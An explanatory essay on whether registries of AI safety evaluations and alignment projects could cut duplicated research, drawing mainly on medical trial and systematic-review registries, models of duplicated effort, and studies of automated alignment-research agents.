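# Registries of AI safety evaluations and alignment projects: could they reduce duplicated effort?

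## What registries are and the research waste they are meant to prevent

A research registry is a searchable list in which scientists enter a study under a permanent number, normally before they begin it. The largest are in medicine. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, which held 593,334 studies on July 10, 2026, according to the official count quoted by MedDeviceGuide (2026). PROSPERO, at the University of York, is a register of systematic reviews, which find and combine all the research on one question by a stated method. It had more than 325,000 records by March 2025, according to the university's *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025).

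Advocates of these registries wanted to make disappointing results harder to bury, since the study's existence would already be on record. They also wanted researchers to be able to check whether someone else was already working on their idea. *Registration of published randomized trials* lists preventing unnecessary duplication first among the uses of a trial registry. Duplication here means asking the same question as an earlier or current study without a reason for repeating it. Deliberately repeating a study to check its result is replication, not duplication.

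No general rule requires AI safety researchers to register their work. Whether a registry would keep them from duplicating effort depends on the kind of registry and on how much of the wasted effort in medical research was duplication.

### The AI research in question

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The testers pick a harm and choose tasks that approximate it, such as exam questions on laboratory virology, a mock company network to break into, or a comparison of how far novices get with and without the model. They give the model tools and instructions meant to bring out its best performance, run the tasks, and compare the scores with those of human experts or with a limit the developer set in advance. Each of these choices can change the result.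 A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may pass with fifty attempts and a search engine, so another team learns very little from hearing only that it failed.

An alignment project is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One team might try a new way of training a model not to deceive its users, while another looks inside the network for signs that the model is withholding information. Some projects take a student a few weeks, and others take a company team a year.

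In 2026, four kinds of organisation do AI safety evaluations and alignment research. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test their own models and employ large alignment teams. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, sometimes before release. University groups and non-profits such as METR usually have less computing power and less access to unreleased models. Much of the output appears as company reports, blog posts and preprints, so journal editors have less power to enforce registration than they had in medicine, where they could refuse unregistered studies.

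### What an entry contains

A trial entry is short, with only twenty fields. A meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) settled on them, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted them. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) prints the list. The registry issues the number and the date. The researchers fill in who is funding the trial, who is responsible for it and whom to contact, then the disease, the treatment, the comparison treatment, who may take part, how many people they plan to enrol and when they expect to start. They also name the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is designed to measure, and when they will measure it, such as "blood pressure at 12 months".

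The number lets a reader match a later article to its plan, and the date shows which came first. The outcome field guards against selective reporting, in which researchers report only some of a study's outcomes, runs or analyses. If the plan listed blood pressure at 12 months and the article emphasizes blood pressure at 3 months, anyone can see that the outcome changed.

Preregistration means recording a study's question, methods and planned analysis, with a date, before its results are known. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* gives it two functions: researchers make their decisions without knowing which choices would make the results look better, and outsiders can judge the risk of bias for themselves. A registry entry may contain little of this information. For example, the twenty fields for trials don't include a statistical analysis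 plan.

PROSPERO's form is more detailed. *PROSPERO at one year* counts 22 required and 18 optional fields, which cover the literature search, the method for combining studies and any subgroups the reviewers plan to analyse. According to Booth, Clarke and colleagues (2012) in *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*, staff check that the submitted form falls within the register's scope and makes sense, but don't judge whether the methods are good. The record then stays up permanently, with dated links to older versions, so readers can see what the reviewers changed and when.

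Someone has to check the entries in a registry. De Angelis and colleagues report that a May 2005 search of ClinicalTrials.gov found entries in which some drug companies had written "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Such an entry fills the field, but people searching for the drug by name won't find it.

### Three lists that share a name

People also use the word "registry" for two other kinds of list, and the difference decides what a searcher can learn.

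A results repository is a database of finished results in a common format, whether or not anyone registered the studies beforehand. ClinicalTrials.gov opened one in September 2008. Sponsors submit tables that show how many participants started and dropped out, what the participants were like at the start, what happened on each planned outcome, and which adverse events occurred. The tables come without discussion or conclusions, according to the site's guide, *About the Results Database*. The site shows a study's plan and results on the same page under different tabs, which is probably one reason people confuse the registry with the results database. Of the 593,334 studies in the July 2026 count, 79,112 had results, about 13%. Many of the others were still running or had no duty to report, so missing results don't necessarily mean that a sponsor broke the law.

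PROSPERO's founders considered storing results but decided against it. Some prospective users they consulted feared that posting a summary would prevent them from publishing a journal article. Booth and colleagues write that a greater worry was that the register could not check the data. PROSPERO therefore holds review plans, with links to publications where the reviewers supply them.

An evaluation catalogue lists available tests and their code, but not who has run them or what the results were. The closest equivalent in medicine would be a supplier's list of laboratory kits.

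Suppose a team wants to test a new AI model for skill in virology. It can download a test from a catalogue and check a results repository for scores that other teams chose to submit. But neither would show that another group began the same test last week, or that a third ran it a year ago and never reported the results. The team would find out about this work only if those groups had registered their plans.

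### How medicine came to register its trials

Medical registries exist because some studies are never reported. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) cites a review of five groups of studies that researchers had followed from their inception. The odds of publication were about two and a half times greater for studies with positive findings. Positive trials were also published about a year sooner.

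Antidepressant trials show how much this can distort the published record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held data from 74 studies of 12 drugs and judged 36 of them negative or questionable. Investigators left 22 of those 36 unpublished, wrote up 11 as if they were positive, and reported only 3 in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the studies had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. In general, rejection by journals explains little of this pattern. Dickersin and Chalmers report that researchers surveyed about why they had not written up a study usually said they were "not interested" in the results.

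In 1986 John Simes pooled all the published trials of treatments for ovarian cancer and found a statistically significant difference between the treatments. The difference was no longer significant when he used only trials that had been registered before anyone knew their results. He proposed an international registry of clinical trials, but little changed for years. *History, Policies, and Laws*, the official timeline of ClinicalTrials.gov, begins with a 1997 US law that required a public registry for trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases. The site opened in February 2000 and at first held mainly government-funded studies.

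A scandal pushed medical journals to require registration. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the Attorney General of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline for suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine might do serious harm. That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals, among them *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after July 1, 2005, and older trials had until September 13 of that year to register. The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, and replied that greater public confidence would make up for it. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* dates the first rise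 in registrations to 2005.

Congress went further in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The party responsible for a trial covered by the law must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and, for approved products, submit results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Fines could reach $10,000 a day. Since January 18, 2017, a rule has also required results from trials of products that the FDA has not approved. *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, the government's summary, also describes the concessions to industry: a company still developing a product can delay submitting results for up to two more years, and the entry for a new medical device ordinarily isn't made public until the FDA clears the device. An internal analysis that the FDA (2026) released found no results on file for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required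 to report them.

PROSPERO opened in February 2011 and brought registration to systematic reviews. Its founders explicitly aimed to reduce unplanned duplication, so it is the closest medical counterpart to a registry meant to reduce duplicated AI research.

### The 85% estimate

Arguments for registries often rely on an estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, that correctable faults waste more than 85% of the money spent on medical research. The paper divides research into four stages: choosing the question, designing the study, publishing it, and writing a report that others can use. The estimate includes only waste from the last three stages.

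*Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, a later article by Glasziou and Chalmers, illustrates the 85% estimate with 100 imaginary projects. About half of registered trials are never published in full, which leaves 50. At least half of published reports lack something a reader needs, such as an outcome or a usable description of the treatment, which leaves 25. About half of those have serious design flaws that the researchers could have avoided, which leaves 12.5.

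0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The loss is 87.5%, which the authors rounded down to 85%. At 85%, the loss on world spending of $200 billion a year is $170 billion.

Multiplying the three rates assumes that the steps are independent. This is not a problem for reporting, because the 50% rate already refers only to published studies. It could be a problem for design, because well-designed trials might be more likely to be published. The authors think the correlation is modest, and its effect on the estimate is limited. If 25 of the 100 projects are published and usable, and 50 of the 100 are well designed, then between 0 and 25 are both, so the waste is between 75% and 100% whatever the correlation.

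Other researchers have since applied the same three tests to actual lists of trials. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global bariatric surgery* found at least one kind of waste in 143 of 171 trials of weight-loss surgery, or 83.6%. This is close to the earlier figure, but the tests are strict. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* (Zeng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) counts a trial as unpublished if it never reached a peer-reviewed journal, and as flawed if the risk of bias is "unclear" on even one point. A risk may be unclear only because the report left something out, so the same omission can count as both poor reporting and poor design.

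The figure also counts as waste some research that may still be useful, such as a trial with one avoidable flaw or an unpublished trial that could be recovered. Glasziou and Chalmers suggest that salvage might retrieve up to 75% of the waste, which looks optimistic on their own numbers. Salvage could recover the 50 unpublished and 25 badly reported projects, but if half of those 75 studies have design flaws, the same share as in the rest, only 37 or 38 would be sound.

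The evidence comes mainly from clinical trials. Glasziou and Chalmers believe that laboratory research before the clinical stage is at least as wasteful, and they may be right. But the figure includes no data on AI research, so it should not be treated as an estimate of waste in that field.

The estimate is even weaker evidence about duplication, because duplication is not one of its three factors. The closest it comes is in the design stage, where Chalmers and Glasziou note that over half of studies go ahead without reference to existing systematic reviews. In one survey they cite, 11 of 24 trial authors had known of the relevant reviews when they designed their studies. These figures measure whether researchers looked for earlier work, but researchers can ask a new question without looking or repeat an old one after looking. Glasziou and Chalmers call the cost of new research planned without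 access to unpublished results "incalculable" and leave it out of the estimate.

A well-designed, fully reported trial would count among the 12.5 successes even if it were the fifth to answer a settled question. The 85% figure could therefore be correct whether no medical study had ever duplicated another or half of them had.

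## When a second study is waste and when it is worth having

Research teams can duplicate each other's work without anyone being careless. Suppose n teams each pick one of k equally good questions at random, without seeing what the others picked. One team misses a given question with probability 1 − 1/k, and all n teams miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The expected number of questions that at least one team studies is therefore:

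k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

If 60 teams each pick one of 100 questions at random, they will cover about 45 different questions on average. Teams that could see and avoid each other's choices would cover 60, so choosing blindly wastes a quarter of their effort.

A registry could add the most coverage when there are about as many teams as questions. If 60 teams chose at random from 1,000 questions, they would cover about 58, and a registry could add only about two. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers. If so, researchers choosing at random would rarely pick the same one.

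But researchers don't choose at random. If half of the 60 teams crowd onto 10 fashionable questions and the other half spread over the remaining 90, they cover only about 35 questions. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, finds a similar pattern in real discoveries, with independent discovery relatively common for ideas known to be big and less so for the rest. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous. That probably underestimates duplicated effort, because it leaves out teams that fail at the same problem.

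### A second attempt at the same problem

Having two teams work on one problem may still be worthwhile, because either might fail. Say each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. If the attempts are independent, the second matters only in the 70% of cases where the first fails, so it raises the chance of at least one success by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the second team does exactly what the first does, and they succeed or fail together, it adds nothing. If the correlation between the two outcomes is r, the gain is 0.21 × (1 − r).

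Even the full 0.21 is less than the 0.3 that the second team would add by working on a different problem of equal difficulty, so joining the first team makes sense only if its problem is at least 1.43 times as important as the other (0.3 ÷ 0.21). A third independent attempt adds 0.147 and a fourth 0.103. Cost also matters. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) simulated parallel trials in which a few outcomes were worth far more than the rest, and the best number of trials fell as each trial became more expensive.

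In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) defend parallel research on these grounds but argue that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. In their main model, two teams each choose a project, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produced it takes the whole reward. When a team chooses a project less like its rival's, it becomes more likely that one will succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this whichever team wins, but the team that made the change gets nothing when its rival wins.

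Splitting credit can encourage duplicated work, as an example with invented numbers shows. One team uses a standard method with a 0.3 chance of success. A second team can copy it, in which case both succeed or both fail, or try an unrelated method with a 0.15 chance. If both teams succeed, they split the credit equally. Copying gives the second team 0.15 of the credit on average, which is half of 0.3. The unrelated method gives it about 0.13, because it gets all the credit when it succeeds alone (0.15 × 0.7) and half when both succeed (0.15 × 0.3 × 0.5). So the team copies, even though copying adds nothing to the chance of a solution and the unrelated method would have added 0.105.

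Economists disagree about whether competition has this effect. In the model in *The road not taken*, more intense competition between firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also thought ambition could help. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all use X-ray crystallography because it gives each of them better odds than guesswork and toy models. But only the models would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

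Kitcher's mathematics shows when a community should divide its effort between methods. In one version, a method with m people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−cm)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and c measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 30 chemists, c = 0.1, and two methods with p = 0.6 and p = 0.3. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 57% chance of success. The best split puts 18 chemists on the better method and 12 on the other, which raises the chance to 71%.

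Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Each chemist divides each method's chance of success by the number of people using it, and compares the results. With the same numbers as before, 24 chemists settle on one method and 6 on the other. Nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is 68%. This result is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's. The prize-seekers spread out more than chemists who ignore each other, but less than would be best for the community.

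Kitcher's prize-seeking scientists need to know roughly how many people are working on each method, and a registry could provide that information. This might not be enough when a method needs a critical mass of people, because a chemist who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing, so everyone can get stuck on the favourite method. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once.

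Showing researchers what others are doing could also make crowding worse. Mandler (2011) argues that scientists who choose the project with the highest expected value will pick slight variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually be worth more. In his model, less communication among scientists can reduce the problem.

Experiments with AI agents give some evidence on this. Wen and colleagues had teams of nine agents research how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, sharing their findings on a forum. Teams without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few ideas. A team whose members each started from a different direction improved faster and finished with a higher score.

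A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found less benefit from variety. Teams of five agents worked on ten alignment failures, again with a shared forum. On sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. But teams that explored more widely did not score higher, and giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not help. Sharing results did seem to help. On the sycophancy task, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

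Variety may have mattered less in the follow-up because each attempt took only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An agent that began with a poor idea could drop it the same day, while a human team may commit to an approach for a year. The agents also ran on the same model, so their attempts were probably more alike than those of separate human teams. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents that shared a model all chose the same main source of training data within an hour. Together they looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets.

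Teams working on the same problem can still take different approaches. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that proposals by AI agents and papers by human researchers addressed the same problems but seldom proposed the same solutions. If a registry listed only the problem, such projects would look like duplicates, although their chances of success might be nearly independent.

### A second check of the same result

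Independence matters just as much when the second study is meant to check the first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A test misses the capability 20% of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm. After one clean test, the probability that the model has the capability is:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%

A second clean test with independent errors lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 7.9% to 1.7%. But if the first test can miss the capability because the team forgot to give the model a search engine, and the second team forgot too, the second test fails whenever the first does and the probability stays at 7.9%. A developer who wants the probability below 5% before releasing the model would therefore get the evidence it needs from the independent test, but not from the copy.

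An exact copy of a study can still catch a coding mistake or a fluke. *Simultaneous Redundant Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making such copies on purpose when labour is plentiful and time is short. Some teams would publish their methods in advance so that others could carry them out at the same time. If one team is delayed, another can still deliver the result, and if two teams get different results, they can immediately look for the reason.

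A commenter on the post compares testing the same hypothesis again with testing new ones. Suppose the leading hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment with a 10% error rate contradicts it. The hypothesis still has a 10% chance of being true, so a second experiment on it is probably a better use of money than testing one with a 1% chance.

Drug regulators typically ask for two phase III trials, the large trials that come before approval. Kim and Hasford (2020) write in *Redundant trials can be prevented* that this is the only case in which regulation calls for testing the same drug for the same condition twice.

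Repetition can also make an uncertain finding much more secure. Glasziou and Chalmers, in *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, give the example of steroids for women who go into labour too early. The first trial found that the drugs clearly reduced early deaths among the babies. Only two of the next seven trials found a statistically significant reduction, but most of the trials were too small to detect the effect reliably, and pooling all eight strengthened the original finding.

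Glasziou and Chalmers nevertheless argue that replicating a study without first searching for earlier work adds to waste. A researcher who hasn't searched may not know that others have already repeated the study, may copy its mistakes, or may miss failed replications that were never published. If the original report describes its methods badly, nobody can tell whether a different result reflects a different method or a mistake in the first study. Glasziou and Chalmers don't give a rule for when "necessary replication" becomes "wasteful duplication", and say that deciding takes judgment.

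### The aprotinin trials

Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, are the standard example of repetition that went on too long. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) collected 64 randomized trials from 1987 to 2002 that compared it with a placebo or no active treatment, and recalculated the pooled result after each one. By the 12th trial, which appeared in 1992, it was clear that aprotinin cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion by about three quarters, but another 52 trials followed.

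On average, reports of these trials cited only 20% of the relevant earlier trials. Just 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median one. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* adds that as the evidence grew, the share of earlier reports cited fell from a high of 33% to 10% among the most recent reports. None of the reports cited the systematic reviews published in the 1990s.

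Some of the 52 trials were probably under way before the 12th came out. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, a study of heart attack treatments, allows for this by counting a trial as entirely redundant only if recruitment began at least a year after guidelines had made the treatment routine. A similar rule would exempt some of the aprotinin trials, but not those that started in the late 1990s.

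Meanwhile, the more important question of how aprotinin compared with cheaper drugs on deaths remained open. *Are antifibrinolytic drugs equivalent in reducing blood loss and transfusion* (2005) pooled the trials that compared them directly, and concluded that small trials and a failure to study clinically relevant outcomes had held back progress. When researchers ran a large comparison in high-risk heart surgery, they stopped it early because more patients were dying on aprotinin. The risk of death was about 50% higher than with the alternatives. So another trial of aprotinin was worth running, provided that it measured deaths rather than transfusions. In a registry search by drug and type of surgery alone, this trial would have looked like another duplicate.

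Kim and Hasford describe the same excess in trials of another treatment, streptokinase, a drug given after a heart attack to dissolve blood clots. By 1973, pooled evidence from eight trials with 2,432 patients showed that it saved lives. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which barely changed the estimate of its benefit.

Stopping research at the first statistically significant pooled result would be a mistake, though, because recalculating after every trial makes it more likely that one result will be significant by chance. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) gathered reports of such recalculations from across medicine. According to Kim and Hasford's summary, 22 showed that a review of existing research would have reduced uncertainty about a treatment. In six others, later trials cast doubt on the early findings.

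How common redundant trials are depends partly on how researchers define redundancy. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* (Lund, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) found 34 studies that looked for redundancy in medical research, and at least nine definitions of when no further study is needed. Almost all of the studies it covered reported redundancy or poor use of earlier evidence, though Lund and colleagues could not rule out publication bias.

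Better access to earlier work would have prevented only some of this repetition. Most of the early aprotinin evidence was already in journals, where researchers could find it without a registry. Other researchers knew about the earlier work and went ahead anyway. In one of the two studies that reported no problem, more than half of the trials had cited an existing systematic review. That study argued that the new trials were justified because the earlier ones were poor and doctors had begun using the treatment in new groups of patients. Lund and colleagues are less sure, since researchers can cite a review without using it to decide whether another trial is needed.

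## Searching before starting: what medical registries achieved

*Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* describes how a registry should prevent duplication. People planning a review search the register for reviews already under way on their topic, then decide whether to go ahead. This works only if the earlier team has registered and its entry is public by the time the later team looks. The later team must also search, find the entry, recognise its own question in it, and then drop or change its plan.

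### Whether there is an entry to find

Most systematic reviews are never registered in PROSPERO. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, cite studies that found that 32% of reviews published in 2018 and 25% of reviews of COVID-19 treatments were registered there. So even if every team planning a COVID-19 treatment review had searched PROSPERO and dropped its plans when it found an earlier review on the same question, teams would not have known about roughly three quarters of the earlier reviews until they were published.

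*Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews* (Helliwell, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 reviews of COVID-19 treatments and preventive measures from the first half of 2020. Only four had been registered, two of them in PROSPERO. Two other teams said they had skipped registration because the crisis was too urgent. That is a weak excuse if the form takes as little time as users reported in 2012, when 79% of those surveyed by PROSPERO's staff said they had finished it within an hour (*PROSPERO at one year*).

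Some teams register their reviews outside PROSPERO. *Where to prospectively register a systematic review* (Pieper and Rombey, 2022) found five registries open to any author. In February 2021 PROSPERO held 106,828 records and the other four held about 6,800 reviews between them, so a team that searched only PROSPERO missed little. It may miss more now. For *What evidence syntheses reveal about PROSPERO, INPLASY, OSF, the Research Registry*, Ferreira, Reis and colleagues (2026) searched for reviews published between 2020 and 2025 that mentioned one of the five, and about 84% of the 37,849 reports retrieved came from the PROSPERO search. They advise searching at least three registries: PROSPERO, the commercial registry INPLASY, and the Open Science Framework, a general platform for research files. One of them works for INPLASY, but the advice is still sensible. They also found that readers couldn't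 open several of the Open Science Framework plans without permission from the people who wrote them.

PROSPERO's growth created a different problem. In the registry's first year, staff took an average of one working day to process a submission, and it held 359 records at the end of the year. New registrations rose from 63 a month in 2012 to 800 a month in 2017, according to *Registration of systematic reviews in PROSPERO*. The University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025) reports 6,458 new registrations in November 2024 and a total that passed 306,000 the next month.

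PROSPERO's staff could not keep up with submissions. Puljak and Lund report that some waited as long as six months, during which a second team could search carefully and not find them. Teams outside the UK probably waited longest, because UK public money funds the registry and its staff gave UK submissions priority. By October 2022 the site was automatically publishing anything that had waited more than 30 days and passed a basic computer check, with a note that staff had not looked at it. Since the March 2025 redesign, entries go public automatically once all their authors approve them, according to the University of York. This should remove most of the delay, though it probably also means less human checking.

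### What reviewers did with the entries they found

COVID-19 was a favourable test for PROSPERO because its staff published entries about the disease within 24 hours on weekdays and added a one-click search for them to the home page. In *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022) counted the duplicates that appeared anyway. All three worked at the York centre that runs the register, so they could see answers that review authors had given privately when registering.

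The researchers took 1,054 registrations from March 2020 to January 2021 covering epidemiology, transmission, treatment and rehabilitation. For the 574 with similar titles, they compared the full entries on patients, treatment or exposure, comparison, outcomes and study type. They counted a review as a duplicate only if its team submitted it after an entry with a similar or identical question had become public. This rule leaves out duplication between teams that could not yet see each other's entries.

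Of the 1,054 reviews, 138 (13%) were duplicates by this definition. The rate was 20% for treatments, about 7.5% each for epidemiology and transmission, and zero for rehabilitation. There were 14 duplicates on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors hoped would work against the virus, and seven on tocilizumab, an anti-inflammatory drug. Puljak and Lund quote a 2013 suggestion that most people would accept two or three similar reviews of a topic but not four. Hydroxychloroquine had 15, counting the first review, so at least 12 were too many by that standard.

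A second review can be worthwhile, such as when a full review replaces a hurried one, but Beresford and colleagues found only two such cases. They found 24 cases in which the earlier review was a "living" one, which its authors keep updating as new studies appear. Those cases make a second review especially hard to justify.

Authors who register a review with PROSPERO must say whether it resembles an existing one. Beresford and colleagues surveyed the contact person for each of the 138 duplicates and compared the 41 replies they received with the answers given at registration.

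| Answer when registering | Duplicates | Survey replies | What respondents said about their search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not similar | 85 | 18 | 8 found no review on the topic; 10 found some but thought their own was different |
| Sufficiently different | 48 | 21 | All 21 had found some or all of the similar reviews |
| Repetition needed | 5 | 2 | Neither had justified the repetition |

So at least 31 of the 41 had found related reviews and gone ahead. Some of the eight who found nothing had used search terms as broad as "COVID-19", which would have returned a huge list. Others had combined several terms, and Beresford and colleagues repeated those searches and found the similar reviews each time. Perhaps these authors didn't read the results closely, or had searched before the earlier entry became public and never looked again.

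PROSPERO's search may also fail when there are few entries to check. *Does the PROSPERO registration prevent double review on the same topic?* (Solla, 2021) describes two teams that registered and published reviews of the same very rare disease in the same period. The registry can't have had many entries on that disease. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show whether either team searched the registry.

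When asked in the survey why they had continued, 13 respondents cited differences in their question or planned analysis, three cited the need for an update, and two cited the poor quality of earlier reviews. Some of these reasons may be good, but outsiders can't tell, because only 33 of the 138 public entries mentioned an earlier registration and only four of those gave a reason for repeating it.

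The count of 138 also depends on what "similar" means, and there is no agreed definition. Two people independently judged the rehabilitation and transmission reviews and a sample of the epidemiology ones, but only one person judged the treatment reviews, which accounted for 98 of the 138 duplicates. Many authors had filled in their forms so badly that even experienced reviewers struggled to compare them. Some authors who insisted that their reviews were different may therefore have been right.

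Another good reason to carry on after finding a similar entry is that the earlier team may never finish. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of systematic reviews evaluating treatments for COVID-19 registered in PROSPERO*, followed 189 reviews. By August 2020, 122 had passed their planned completion date, but PROSPERO listed only 11 as completed. Puljak and Lund cite a study of registered reviews about pain, half of which were never published. If that rate holds elsewhere, a team that always stops when it finds an existing entry will leave the question unanswered half the time. Researchers call these abandoned entries "zombie reviews". Puljak and Lund advise writing to the earlier authors to ask whether they are still working on the review, which only helps if the authors reply.

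### How many duplicates PROSPERO prevented

Nobody knows how many duplicates PROSPERO prevented. Beresford and colleagues counted the duplicates that went ahead despite the register, and a team that found an earlier entry and dropped its plan would never have filled in the form. The study is compatible with 138 other teams having done that, which would mean PROSPERO halved the number of duplicates, or with only ten, which would mean it prevented about 7% of them. The survey doesn't answer the question either, because it went only to people who had continued, and those with a good reason for continuing may have been more willing to reply.

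There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison of registered and unregistered reviews, so the closest available figures come from two different studies. Helliwell and colleagues examined 31 published reviews, nearly all unregistered, and 10 (32%) were about hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine. Of the 189 registered reviews that Zhang and colleagues examined, 26 (14%) were about either drug.

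This might mean that teams with access to a register spread out more. But the first group consists of published reviews and the second of plans, so the gap could also arise if reviews of a famous drug were quicker to finish or easier to publish. PROSPERO also had 26 registrations on the same drugs by early June 2020, so teams don't seem to have been avoiding each other. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that low registration may explain why 10 reviews of one topic appeared within four months, but the crowding inside PROSPERO makes it doubtful that this was the main reason.

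Puljak and Lund want registration to be compulsory, but they call its effect on redundant reviews a hypothesis that "remains to be confirmed". PROSPERO's old backlog might offer a way to test it, because UK entries became public sooner than others. If visible entries deter later teams, questions that UK teams registered should have attracted fewer duplicates in the following months than similar questions from elsewhere. Researchers would need the submission dates, which PROSPERO holds.

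### Hydroxychloroquine trials

Clinical trials are a harder test for the idea that registration prevents duplication, because journals and laws had already made registration routine. Researchers still started many similar COVID-19 trials. *Open science saves lives* reports that 218 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine were under way or finished by April 26, 2020. Six weeks later, Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov alone and found 674 COVID-19 trials, of which 143 tested chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine. Trials of these two drugs accounted for 86% of the planned enrolment in US prevention trials.

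Kouzy and colleagues accept that overlapping trials let researchers check each other's results. But they worry that trials competing for the same patients may all end up too small, and that running many trials makes a false success more likely. If a drug did nothing and each trial had a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, the 132 randomized trials in their count would produce about three false successes (132 × 0.025 = 3.3), and those might be the ones doctors heard about.

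Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, followed 192 randomised trials of these drugs as treatments, all registered by the end of 2021. Among those that stated a target size, 44% planned to enrol 100 patients or fewer. By October 2022, 70% of the trials had no public results. In February 2021, a review by Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews, had concluded that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on deaths and that researchers should stop testing it. Eight of the 192 trials were registered after that review.

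Those eight are the clearest duplicates, but they make up only 4% of the total. The other 184 teams registered while the question was still open, when several independent trials were worth having, but too many of their trials were small. A team that found 50 similar trials in a registry could have joined one of the larger ones, or at least measured the same outcomes in its own trial so that someone could pool the results later. Kouzy and colleagues recommend both, and they want ethics committees and regulators to help organise this. A registry would help teams find partners, but someone would still have to persuade them to work together.

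Searchers also need up-to-date entries. Fincham and colleagues also studied trials of corticosteroids and vitamin D, and found journal articles for 77 trials across the three treatments. The registries still listed 39 of those trials as "ongoing". A few of the 39 had published only an interim report, but Fincham and colleagues think many of the teams had finished their trials and never updated the entries.

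### Funders who search before they pay

Funders may be better placed than researchers to act on what they find in a registry, because they haven't yet spent months on the idea and can refuse to fund it. The UK's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which pays for PROSPERO, piloted compulsory registration in one of its programmes in May 2011 and extended it to the others that November. Davies (2012), then the government's Chief Medical Officer, predicted in *The importance of PROSPERO to the National Institute for Health Research* that the register would help avoid unplanned duplication.

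Three years later, the University of York's *PROSPERO registrations reach milestone* (2015) quoted her as saying that the NIHR "has already been able to avoid commissioning duplicate reviews". This is the most direct claim that PROSPERO prevented duplication, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from a press release celebrating the register's first 10,000 records, and she represented the organisation that funded the register. She gave no number or example.

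*PROSPERO at one year* makes a similar claim, also without data. Its authors, who all sat on the register's advisory group, knew that commissioners routinely searched PROSPERO before ordering new reviews, and inferred that this was already preventing duplication. The claim is plausible, because a funder loses very little by dropping an idea, but searching doesn't guarantee that anyone changes their plans, as the COVID-19 survey showed. The NIHR could have supported the claim by keeping a list of the proposals it turned down after a search.

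Even a careful funder can only stop work that needs its money. Zhang and colleagues found that 72% of the registered COVID-19 treatment reviews had no funding. In the survey of duplicate reviews, 87.5% of respondents had received no specific funding for their review.

### The similarity check

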